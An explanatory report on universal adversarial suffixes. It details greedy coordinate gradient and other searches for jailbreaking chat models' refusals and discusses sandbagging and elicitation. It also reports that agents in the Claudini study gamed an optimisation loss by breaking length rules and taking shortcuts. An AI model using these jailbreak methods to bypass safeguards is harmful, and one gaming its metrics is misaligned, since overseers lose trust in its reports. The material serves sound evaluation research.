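# Universal adversarial suffixes for language models: telling elicited ability from forced answers

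## What is a universal adversarial suffix, and why use one to measure ability?

A universal adversarial suffix is a short string of text that changes a language model's behaviour on many different inputs. An automatic search produces the string, and the user appends it unchanged to every input. Researchers first built such strings to make models fail, but a string can also raise a model's score on a test. The higher score alone doesn't show whether the model already had the ability and lacked the right cue, or whether the string pushes it towards answers that happen to match the answer key.

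In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They put a blank after each review and judged the model's answer by which words it favoured there. With their own phrase, "this movie was", before the blank, RoBERTa classified 85.2% of the test reviews correctly. With "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", a string found by an automated search, it classified 91.4% correctly. BERT, a smaller model of the same kind, improved from 63.2% to 82.3% with a string found for it the same way.

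Shin and colleagues conclude that both models have a strong knowledge of sentiment. However, some of the six-point gain may be due to the words accepted as verdicts rather than the string. The hand-written version accepted one word for each verdict, "fantastic" or "terrible". The searched version used a separate procedure to choose the accepted words and allowed up to five for each verdict. In the team's own checks, going from one accepted word to three raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about ten points.

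### From a string to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Unlike most current models, which continue a text, BERT and RoBERTa fill in a blank, but they also assign a probability to every token in their vocabulary.

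The prompt is everything the model receives, and the suffix is the part that comes after the question. The model is frozen throughout, meaning that its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. This makes a suffix attractive for measuring ability. If a tester retrains a model and its score goes up, the new training may have added the ability, whereas adding a suffix leaves the weights as they were. But a higher score with a suffix doesn't prove that the ability was already in the weights, because the suffix is also an input, and the tester chose it through a search that used correct answers.

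How the tester reads off an answer matters here as well. On a multiple-choice test she often ignores what the model would write. She compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and counts the largest as the model's choice. Where the answers are categories, she can add up the probabilities of several words that stand for the same category. This is how Shin and colleagues scored the film reviews:

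p(y | prompt) = Σ p(blank = w | prompt), summed over the words w that stand for label y.

For RoBERTa, the words standing for "positive" included "marvelous" and "philanthrop". Under either method, only the ranking of the options affects the score. A suffix that made "C" somewhat more probable on every question would therefore change the score, even without helping the model connect a question with its answer.

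Scores are usually compared with chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 25% when each question has four options. On 100 questions, a guesser's score will typically be about four points above or below that. A model that answers C every time also scores 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. But if C is correct on 40 of the 100 questions, it scores 40%, even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

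Scores well below chance are also informative. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a principle that clinical neuropsychologists use to detect feigned memory loss. Someone who cannot answer forced-choice questions performs at chance, so someone who does significantly worse must have access to the right answers and be avoiding them. When told to underperform, the small language models in that study favoured certain answer positions instead of behaving like the feigning patients.

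Finally, the search needs questions with known answers, called training questions. Held-out questions are those used neither to find the suffix nor to choose it over other candidates. Shin and colleagues used training reviews to propose and compare tokens, a development set to pick the best string from the whole search, and a test set to report accuracy. Only the test set is held out, because the development set helped determine which string they chose.

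### Universal, transferable and single-input suffixes

A universal suffix is a single string that works across different inputs, though not necessarily on every input or every model. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term for text and limited it to inputs from a given dataset, so a string that works on film reviews may have no effect on emails.

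Suffixes can also be more or less universal. *FlipJev* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns decisions about documents, by searching for one suffix on each of nine datasets and then applying it unchanged to held-out documents. The suffixes flipped Jev's decision on 114 of 264 held-out documents, or 43%. No decisions flipped when the suffix was left out or replaced with a neutral note. The suffixes need not be gibberish. The one for emails read "question: is below 'no' accurate", and it flipped the decision on 14 of 30 emails.

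A single-input suffix is found by searching on one input and only has to work on that input. It is often weaker than a universal suffix, even though it is tailored to its input. A separate search on each document, with 2,000 queries per document, flipped 32% of *FlipJev*'s targets. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, saw the same pattern when they attacked chatbots' refusals. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, separate searches succeeded on 56% of harmful requests, while one suffix found using 25 requests succeeded on 84% of 100 new ones.

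A transferable suffix works on models other than the one on which the search ran. Transferability is separate from universality, but the literature does not always distinguish the two. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) use "universal" to mean transferable in their title, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They tested 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes found on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not reliably work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa. Yet on models whose safety training consisted only of imitating good examples, most suffixes did generalise to unsafe requests not used in the search, which came from five domains. In this report's terms, those suffixes were universal but not reliably transferable.

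Zou and colleagues' figures also vary widely between target models. A suffix that they found using four open models raised the success rate on 388 harmful requests from 1.8% to 47.4% on GPT-3.5, but only from zero to 1.8% on Claude 2. Such differences determine whether the attack is worth trying for an attacker who cannot inspect the target. They matter less to a tester who has access to the model and can run the search on it directly. She needs the suffix to be universal, because a test score describes performance across many questions.

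### One search for attack and measurement

In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea of a universal perturbation, a single change that misleads an image classifier on most images. Wallace and colleagues adapted it to text. Their best-known string, "zoning tapping fiennes", cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when they placed it in front of each review. They allowed strings at either end of the input, so a prefix can do the same job as a suffix. A single word could be enough in a task where the model must say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they put "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model labelled as contradictions 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence did follow from the first.

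Their search chose the string s to minimise an average error over inputs x:

average over x of L(ỹ, f(s, x)),

where f is the model, L measures how far its output lies from a target, and ỹ is the target label. The target is the same for every input. The first universal strings were thus built to fix the answer whatever the input was, and their inventors valued them partly for that reason: a string that works regardless of context exposes general habits of the model.

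A year later Shin and colleagues, a team that again included Eric Wallace and Sameer Singh, used a variant of the same search to elicit knowledge from a language model. Instead of targeting one label ỹ for all inputs, they searched for the string that made the correct labels most probable across the training examples. Although the correct label now varies between examples, this objective can still reward a string that pushes the model toward one answer regardless of the input. If 80% of the training examples have the same correct label, a string that makes that label more probable everywhere will improve the objective.

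Zou and colleagues then adapted the method from measurement back to attack. They wanted chat models to comply with requests the models had been trained to refuse, so they searched for a suffix that made the reply likely to begin with an agreement such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. They describe their search as "a simple extension of the AutoPrompt method", and the earlier move from attack to measurement had also required modest changes to the algorithm.

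We can see what a suffix has drawn out of a model more easily when it overcomes a refusal than when it changes a multiple-choice answer. If a model responds to twenty tokens of nonsense with a page of correct, detailed instructions, the detail is very unlikely to have come from the suffix. A multiple-choice answer is only one letter, which a suffix could easily supply. But even overcoming a refusal is limited evidence of ability, because Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model made a reasonable attempt at the request, which doesn't guarantee that the instructions would work.

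### Why weak prompts are a problem

Testers look for strange strings mainly because a low score under one prompt proves little. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested BERT's recall of facts by having it fill in blanks. Given "DirectX is developed by" and a blank, BERT's first choice was Intel. Given a blank followed by "released the DirectX", the same model correctly chose Microsoft. Jiang and colleagues infer that any given prompt yields only a lower bound on what a model knows. By finding better phrasings, and combining several for each type of fact, they raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%. Shin and colleagues later reached 43.3% on the same benchmark with a single string, found by search, for each type of fact.

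Measuring ability accurately matters more when the question is whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack than when it is whether BERT can name the maker of DirectX. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on tests of such dangerous abilities, but the results depend so heavily on the prompt that it is hard to show with confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, warn that failing to bring out a model's abilities could lead to catastrophic decisions about its deployment.

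A model can perform much better with determined elicitation than with a casual prompt. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. But the institute's list of techniques includes outside tools and teams of cooperating models, so the figure doesn't measure what a suffix can do alone.

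A model may also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance during evaluation, distinct from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. Wording prompts more carefully may not help with a sandbagging model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train models to underperform and another try to expose them, and found that prompting did not reliably elicit the hidden performance.

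Developers and regulators have begun to act on the worry. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review before the company used the model internally, which included checks for sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as requiring signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, interprets that requirement as covering sandbagging.

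### The opposite error

A tester can also credit a model with an ability it lacks. This error is easy to overlook when the main fear is missing an ability, because any method that raises scores then looks like progress, especially an automatic search for strings that raise them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that misjudged capabilities can harm patients when hospitals and others deploy AI systems too early, and can give policymakers a distorted picture of the effects on jobs.

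Safety testers face a similar problem, because a jump in a model's score doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging, or deliberately holding back. Taylor and colleagues found that a little training on the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too.

Greenblatt and colleagues offer an informal rule for telling whether a prompt finds an ability or supplies it. A model has an ability if it shows it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the ability. If the task is to translate single French words into English, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. A suffix of five or twenty tokens is too short to hold a dictionary, but it can easily hold a common answer. For their factual questions, Shin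 and colleagues barred the search from using proper nouns or any correct answer from the training data, to prevent what they called "cheating".

A model can score surprisingly well by always giving the most common answer. In the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues used, more than half of the correct answers to the native-language questions are "French". Giving the most common answer to each type of question would score 22.0% on the whole benchmark, compared with 31.1% for BERT with the original hand-written prompts. The same strategy scored 2.2% when Jiang and colleagues gave every distinct answer equal weight.

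Searched strings can also raise accuracy by favouring one label. Shin and colleagues tested BERT on pairs of sentences, where the model had to choose between "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". With a searched string it scored 62.3%, but always answering "neutral" would have scored 56.7%. On a version of the test with the three labels equally common, it scored 55.4% against a chance level of 33.3%, so the string did more than favour one label. But they acknowledge that when the training data are badly unbalanced, the strings their search finds often just make the majority label more likely.

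## How is one suffix optimised across many inputs?

Searches like that of Shin and colleagues can end up favouring the majority label because of the quantity that they minimise.

A tester starts with N training inputs, x₁ to x_N. For each input xᵢ she writes down a target yᵢ, the output she wants from the model. She then looks for K tokens, s = (s₁, …, s_K), that make this average as small as possible:

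(1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, s, yᵢ), where L(xᵢ, s, yᵢ) = −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, s).

L is the loss on one input. It is zero if the model gives the target a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The loss is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 2.30 at 0.1. The model is frozen, so the search can lower the average loss only by changing the suffix.

Research teams use slightly different versions of this formula. For a target with several tokens, −log p is a sum with one term per token, so long targets count for more than short ones. Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens. Dividing makes no difference when every target is a single letter.

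Optimising a suffix is hard because there are so many possible ones. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10¹⁰² different suffixes of 20 tokens. Even changing a single token in a given suffix allows about 2.6 million alternatives, and to test them all, the tester would have to run the model on each one once per training input. The tester therefore needs a method that tries only a tiny, well-chosen fraction of the possible suffixes.

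### Two kinds of target

An attacker can use the same target for every input, as Wallace and colleagues did. Attacks on refusals use a target that varies little between inputs. It starts with a fixed phrase of agreement and then restates the particular request.

Zou and colleagues included the restatement because, if the target were only the word "Sure", a suffix could reach it by making the model drop the request. Their example is a suffix that adds "Nevermind, tell me a joke", so that the model would agree and then tell a joke. This is a case of answer forcing, in which the suffix fixes or tilts the answer whatever the question is. Tying each target to its own input made this less likely.

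A tester looking for an ability uses the correct answer to each question as the target. She hopes for elicitation, which means getting the model to use an ability or knowledge it already has but does not show by default. Although the targets now differ between questions, forcing can still lower the average loss, sometimes as much as elicitation does.

Suppose a test has two options, A and B, and A is correct on seven of the ten training questions. Without a suffix, the model gives each option a probability of 0.5 on every question, so the average loss is 0.693. A forcing suffix that raises the probability of A to 0.7 on every question lowers the average loss to 0.611. An eliciting suffix that helps the model tell the questions apart, and raises the probability of the correct option to 0.543 on every question, lowers the loss to the same value. The two suffixes are equally good as measured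 by the loss, although the eliciting suffix yields 100% accuracy and the forcing suffix yields 70% without using the questions.

We can also work out when forcing pays. Suppose a suffix adds the same amount b to the log-odds of A, log(p/(1 − p)), on every question. At b = 0, the slope of the average loss is

(average probability that the model gives to A) − (share of questions on which A is correct).

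If this is negative, pushing the model towards A lowers the loss. In the example it is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2.

Making A and B correct equally often may not solve the problem, because the model's answer prior, the probabilities it gives each answer before considering the question, may be lopsided. If the model gives A a probability of 0.8 on every question and A is correct on half of them, the slope is 0.3, so a push towards B lowers the loss. Moving the model to 0.5 on every question cuts the average loss from 0.916 to 0.693, although the model is no better at telling questions apart.

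Ho and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity when they tried to make models answer from a document even when it contradicted what the models knew, such as a passage claiming that the BBC developed macOS. They searched for a 20-token suffix to put after the passage, with the planted answer as the target. When they searched on one passage at a time, they could not tell from the loss alone whether the suffix made the model follow the passage or brought in the planted answer itself. They therefore kept the suffix and blanked out the answer in the passage. Llama 3.1 then gave the planted answer 15% of the time, compared with 99% when the passage was intact. When they replaced the planted answer with another name of the same type, Llama gave the new name 90% of the time, so the suffix was mostly making it follow the passage. The evidence is weaker for Gemma 2, which gave the new name only 59% of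 the time.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

The best-known search method is greedy coordinate gradient, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It changes one token at a time and uses the gradient, the slope of the loss in every direction, to guess which changes are worth testing.

Tokens are separate items with nothing in between, so finding the slope of a loss with respect to a token takes a trick, which *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains clearly. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, by looking up the token's row in a large table. Multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's place and 0 everywhere else, gives the same result. Unlike the lookup, this multiplication has a slope, so one backward pass through the model gives the slope of the loss with respect to every vocabulary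 entry at every position of the suffix.

Each step of the search then goes as follows.

1. For each position j and each possible replacement v, estimate how much the loss would change if v replaced the current token sⱼ. The estimate is the slope for v minus the slope for sⱼ.
2. At each position, shortlist the k replacements with the largest estimated fall in loss. Zou and colleagues used k = 256 and a suffix of 20 tokens, so their shortlists held 5,120 possible swaps.
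3. Pick B of these swaps at random. They used B = 512.
4. Run the model with each of the B new suffixes and compute the exact loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start again from there. They ran 500 steps.

The exact check in step 4 is necessary because a slope describes very small changes, while swapping one token for another is a large change. A shortlisted token may therefore be useless or harmful. The check also accounts for most of the computation. In 500 steps the search tests 256,000 suffixes, and if it checks each one on 25 inputs, it runs the model 6.4 million times.

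Step 5 takes the best of the 512 candidates even if all of them are worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. Researchers therefore save the best suffix so far. Ho and colleagues, for example, checked their universal suffix every 25 steps on eight of the training passages and kept the version with the lowest loss.

Shin and colleagues had already combined a gradient shortlist with an exact check, but their search chose one position at each step and tested replacements only there. Greedy coordinate gradient tests swaps at all positions in the same step. This small change had a large effect on the more resistant of the two models that Zou and colleagues attacked, as their results below show.

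### A swap that helps two questions and hurts a third

The search for a universal suffix scores each token swap by the average loss over all the training inputs, so it can keep a swap that raises the loss on some of them. In a made-up example with three two-option questions, the correct answers are A, A and B, and the search compares two replacements for one token of the suffix, "river" and "stone". The table gives invented probabilities for the correct answer to each question.

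| Suffix | Question 1 (answer A) | Question 2 (answer A) | Question 3 (answer B) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| With "river" | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| With "stone" | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

"River" helps with the first two questions and hurts the third. Its average loss is the lowest, so the search keeps it. The model now answers two questions correctly instead of one, but the probability of A has gone up on all three, from 0.30 to 0.60, from 0.40 to 0.70 and from 0.40 to 0.60. We'd expect this pattern from a token that pushes the model towards A.

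"Stone" makes the correct answer more likely on every question, and the model also answers two of the three correctly with it. It is the better candidate for elicitation, but the search discards it because its loss is 0.02 higher.

The result depends on the mix of training questions. If we add a fourth question with the same losses as the third, the average loss is 0.68 with "river" and 0.56 with "stone", so the search keeps "stone" instead.

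The example also shows that a larger drop in loss doesn't always bring a larger gain in accuracy. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.60 to 0.99 lowers the loss on that question by 0.50 but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the model was already choosing that answer. On another question, an increase from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers the loss by only 0.20 but changes the model's answer from wrong to right.

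### Adding the inputs gradually

With several inputs, the search adds up their gradients to make the shortlist and adds up their losses to choose the winner. Before adding the gradients, Zou and colleagues limited each one to a length of one so that an input with a large gradient could not dominate the shortlist.

They began the search with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the requests so far. They report that this gave better results than starting with all 25.

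Ho and colleagues found the opposite on two of their three models. They searched for one suffix over 20 passages, each with its own planted answer, and tested it on new passages. Using all 20 passages from the start, instead of adding them gradually, raised the success rate from 82% to 86% on Mistral and from 80% to 91% on Gemma, while Llama stayed at about 97%. They attribute this to the rule for adding passages, which was based only on the first token of the model's answer. A passage could count as unsolved even when the full answer gave the planted fact, which would delay the addition of the others. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

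On a multiple-choice test, the gradual approach has a further drawback. If the search starts with one question whose answer is C, any suffix that makes C likely on every question solves it perfectly. The search therefore begins with pure answer forcing and has to undo it as questions are added. A tester can avoid this by starting with a set of questions in which each letter is correct equally often, although forcing can still improve the score because of the model's own answer prior.

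### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues used 25 training requests and 100 new ones on two chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table compares greedy coordinate gradient with Shin and colleagues' search and with two methods that use the continuous approach described below.

| Search method | Vicuna-7B, new requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat, new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 98% | 84% |
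| Shin and colleagues' search | 98% | 35% |
| Continuous, with Gumbel–softmax | 6% | 0% |
| Continuous, with repeated rounding to real tokens | 3% | 1% |

On the 25 training requests, greedy coordinate gradient succeeded 100% and 88% of the time, so its suffixes lost little on new requests. The Llama 2 results also show that drawing conclusions from a failed search is risky. A researcher who had only Shin and colleagues' method would have thought the model much harder to attack than it was. The same risk applies when a tester's search fails to raise a score.

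In another experiment, Zou and colleagues tried to make the models output exact strings, which averaged 16 tokens. They ran a separate search for each string, and the search could choose all 20 tokens of the user prompt. It succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2. These prompts were not universal, but they show how precisely a short prompt can control a model's output.

Longer searches weren't always better. When Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on models not used in the search, the success rate rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, even though the loss on the original models did not go back up. They took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the suffix was becoming too closely adapted to the original models.

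### Searching with soft tokens

A search can use soft tokens, which are mixtures of many tokens, instead of swapping whole tokens. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust every position of the suffix a little at each step.

A common way to do this is the Gumbel–softmax relaxation. For each position k in the suffix, the tester stores an adjustable score W for every token v in the vocabulary. She converts these scores into shares that add up to 1:

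P(k, v) = exp((W(k, v) + g(k, v)) / τ) / Σᵤ exp((W(k, u) + g(k, u)) / τ).

The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens u. The model receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by these shares, in place of a real token's embedding. Because the loss now changes smoothly with the scores, the tester can compute its slope and use it to adjust the scores. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* (Soor, Ghosh and Sur, 2025) uses this formula to find suffixes that lower models' accuracy, but the formula works just as well for finding suffixes that raise it.

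The g terms are random numbers that the search redraws from the Gumbel distribution at each step. They keep the search from settling too early on the first tokens that look good. With Gumbel noise, picking the token with the largest W + g selects each token with probability proportional to exp(W). The noise therefore imitates choosing a real token at random, with higher-scoring tokens chosen more often.

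The temperature τ controls how evenly the mixture is spread across tokens. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and we ignore the noise, their shares at τ = 1 are 0.73 and 0.27. At τ = 0.1, the first token has more than 99.99% of the mixture, so the soft token is almost a real one. Searches usually start at a high temperature to explore, then lower it gradually.

At the end, the tester picks the highest-scoring token at each position, which can ruin the suffix. A mixture of 60% of one token and 40% of another may have an effect that neither token has alone, and the optimised suffix may depend on such mixtures at all 20 positions. Researchers call the resulting loss in performance the projection gap. It is a likely reason the continuous methods did so badly in Zou and colleagues' comparison.

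More recent work suggests that searches can largely avoid the gap. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) lowered the temperature gradually, so that the mixtures were close to real tokens before conversion. Their search took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for greedy coordinate gradient on the same hardware, and its suffixes had a higher success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat. But they made only one suffix per configuration for these long runs, and they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. This measure is generous, since 39% of replies in another of their experiments passed it with no suffix, and two safety classifiers flagged none of those replies as harmful.

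In *LARGO*, Li, Wang and Mao (2025) optimise a soft suffix over batches of ten requests, prompt the same model to put the result into words, and start another round from those words. The resulting suffixes read like ordinary English.

For a test of ability, only the score after conversion to real tokens counts. Llama-2-7B's embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, so a soft suffix of 20 positions contains 81,920 freely adjustable numbers. That is plenty of room to teach the model, meaning to give it task information from the training examples that it didn't have before. Twenty real tokens can hold much less of this information.

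### Searching without gradients

A tester who cannot see inside a model cannot compute gradients, but she can still search if the provider reports output probabilities. She changes the suffix, recomputes the average loss and keeps the change if the loss falls. Without gradients to shortlist candidates, more of her trials are wasted. The method in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024) narrows the choice by extending the suffix one token at a time, taking candidates from the model's own next-token predictions and keeping the best few partial suffixes. Its searches on ten requests at a time produced suffixes that also worked on some of 80 new requests. If the provider returns only text, the tester has to score the text of the replies instead. *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA* (2024) averages such a score over many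 inputs and over the model's varying replies to each. These searches can need fairly few trials. The one behind *FlipJev* was limited to 5,000 candidates per dataset, about a fiftieth of the number that greedy coordinate gradient tests in 500 steps.

### Optimisers in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work builds on greedy coordinate gradient and tries to fix its weaknesses. One weakness is that it follows a single path, so a poor starting point can leave it stuck where no single swap helps. Cardoso and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched for text that strongly activates particular features inside a model. Prompts optimised side by side often ended with very different losses. They used a gradient-free search to find several good starting points, and kept the resulting groups of prompts separate.

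Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, spread the effort in a similar way. They replaced one run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30, then continued the four most promising suffixes for 50 steps each, keeping the total at 500. With this change and a new rule for choosing among suffixes, the success rate of a single suffix on 200 test requests rose from 43.7% to 78.7% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Part of the improvement came from the new rule, since the rate was 65.2% when they used it only for the final choice and not for picking the four.

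Xiao and colleagues give extra weight to the requests with the highest loss. If the search minimises the average loss instead, it may keep working on easy requests and make little progress on hard ones, because a request that the suffix already handles well can still have some loss left. They note that the problem is smaller in classification, where an example that the model already gets right often adds little to the loss.

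A tester should be careful about borrowing this rule, because on a test of ability, the questions with the highest loss may well be those the model cannot answer. A suffix cannot elicit an ability the model lacks, so the search can lower the loss on those questions only by teaching the model or by forcing the right letter. Giving those questions more weight would make both more likely.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation needed to find suffixes. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal state, which avoids the backward pass. In attacks that change embeddings directly, this produced more than six times as many successful attacks per second as before, although a smaller share of attempts succeeded. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) replaces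 the search with a small generator, trained on 1,686 suffixes from earlier searches, that samples new ones in a fraction of a second. But it counts a request as a success if any of the sampled suffixes works on it, so its success rates don't measure how universal a single suffix is.

AI agents now also design optimisers. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave 33 existing methods and their results to agents such as Claude Code and asked for a better method. The agents repeatedly wrote a new method, tested it with a fixed amount of computing power and used the result to plan the next one. Their best method reached about a tenth of the loss of the best automatically tuned existing method. Most of the progress came from combining and adjusting known ideas, and the winning method builds on a continuous relaxation. The agents also depended heavily on the methods they were given. Claude Opus 4.6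 reached a loss of 2.12 when given only greedy coordinate gradient, compared with 0.12 when given all 33 methods.

The task in these experiments was to make a model output ten random tokens, using a 15-token suffix as the only input. There was no question to answer, so a low loss shows only that a method can force a specific output. The methods also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in its input. The best new methods made it output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned existing method.

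The agents sometimes lowered the loss in ways the researchers had not intended. After running out of real improvements in a related experiment, Claude made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and tried many random starting values to find one that happened to give a low loss. The training loss fell sharply, but the methods did no better on new targets. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that did work on new targets. The suffix was longer than the target, so GPT-5.5's method could start the search from a suffix that already contained the target. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any other agent's method, but the researchers excluded it from the main comparison because it was not a better optimiser. On a multiple-choice test, the equivalent shortcut is a suffix that contains the most common correct letter.

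## How does eliciting an ability differ from forcing an answer?

A suffix that contains the most common correct letter is easy to classify. Other cases need definitions, but "answer forcing" isn't a standard term in this sense, and the literature doesn't define it. A working definition can start from what the model's correct answers depend on.

In most cases, testers can tell an elicited ability from a forced answer by asking whether the model's answer would change if they changed the question to make another answer correct, and whether the model had the information it needed before they added the suffix.

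With elicitation, the model's answers depend on the questions, and the information behind them was already in its weights. With teaching, the answers also depend on the questions, but the model lacked some of the information and got it from labelled examples, through the suffix or through training. With answer forcing, the answers don't depend on the questions, because the suffix pushes the model the same way whichever answer is correct. Format repair changes only how the model writes its answer. The model had already worked out the answer, and its score goes up because the grader can now read it.

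In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between eliciting and teaching for fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task. Fine-tuning elicits an ability when it brings out structure the model already had, and teaches one when it adds structure the model lacked. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a model with a hidden ability and a model with none can start from the same score and both improve with training.

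It is hard to define what it means for a model to have an ability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two definitions. Under the first, a model has an ability over a set of inputs if it reliably gives the right outputs on that set. Under the second, it has the ability if some part of its internal machinery can do the task, whether or not that part is ever active. People who speak of hidden abilities usually mean something like the second, but a test score is evidence of ability in the first sense, and it depends heavily on the set of inputs. For example, if the correct answer to every question in the set is yes, a model that always answers yes has the ability under the first definition.

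*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. Multiple-choice tests aren't sound because a letter chosen for the wrong reason can still pass, which makes answer forcing possible. A test is incomplete if its grader rejects correct answers in the wrong format, which makes format repair possible.

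A strict grader can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. *MultiLoKo*, a set of questions about local knowledge in 31 languages, asks for answers of a word or a short phrase. *MultiLoKo* (2025) reports that chat models often replied in full sentences or put "answer is" in front. In Japanese they often added the polite verb "desu", which is enough to fail an exact match. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked a large Qwen model to put its answers to school maths problems in a box. It left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 replies, about four in five, and their strict grader could not read those replies. A suffix that only restored the box would have made the grader accept every correct answer among them.

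Testers can check for format repair by also grading answers on content alone. Ariel and colleagues used a second grader that accepted correct answers in the wrong form. Human raters looked at 215 answers that only this grader had accepted and judged 98.1% of them correct.

### Forced early answers

"Forced answering" has another meaning that is more common in recent work. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses the term for cutting off a model's written reasoning partway through and asking for its final choice. Researchers do this to find out how much the answer depends on the reasoning.

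Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, applied the idea to a model trained to forecast world events. They gave it an empty reasoning section and started its answer, so it had to finish the answer without reasoning first. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer it most often gave after reasoning. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. They conclude that the model has mostly settled on a forecast before it starts to reason.

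The researchers controlled when the model answered but not what it answered. The forecast will change if the question is about a different election, so this isn't answer forcing in the sense used here.

Early answers can still mislead a tester, usually by making a model look worse than it is. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) describes how a suffix that demands an immediate answer can spoil an unfinished calculation. Some of the wrong answers had the right magnitude but the wrong sign. A model that has worked out nothing by the time it must answer may also fall back on its answer prior, and the result then looks much like forcing.

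### Constant answers, tilts and tuned suffixes

The crudest way to force an answer is to make the model give the same one for every input. Wallace and colleagues came close to this with the word "nobody", which made one model label almost every sentence pair in a group as a contradiction. A tester can spot this pattern by counting how often the model gives each answer.

A tilt in the answer prior is harder to see. Suppose a model's log-odds of yes are −2.0 on one question, −0.4 on another and +1.0 on a third. A suffix that adds 1 to each gives −1.0, +0.6 and +2.0, so only the second answer changes from no to yes. The model still gives a mixture of answers, and its answers stay the same wherever it had a strong preference. A tilt changes answers where the model was unsure, which is also where a tester might hope to see elicitation.

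The most powerful method is to tune a separate suffix for each question toward an answer the tester already knows. When Ho and colleagues searched for a separate suffix for each passage, the suffixes made three models give the planted answer on 98% to 100% of the passages each had resisted. The suffixes worked mainly by making the models follow the passage.

Even so, the effect could be very narrow. After planting a fact, such as that the BBC developed macOS, Ho and colleagues asked questions whose answers follow from it, such as which country the developer of macOS is based in. Llama's answers fitted the planted fact on only 16% of these questions, while Gemma's did on 77%. When they asked Llama the original question again, it repeated the planted answer 17% of the time. An answer that a tuned suffix produces may therefore have little connection with what the model says next.

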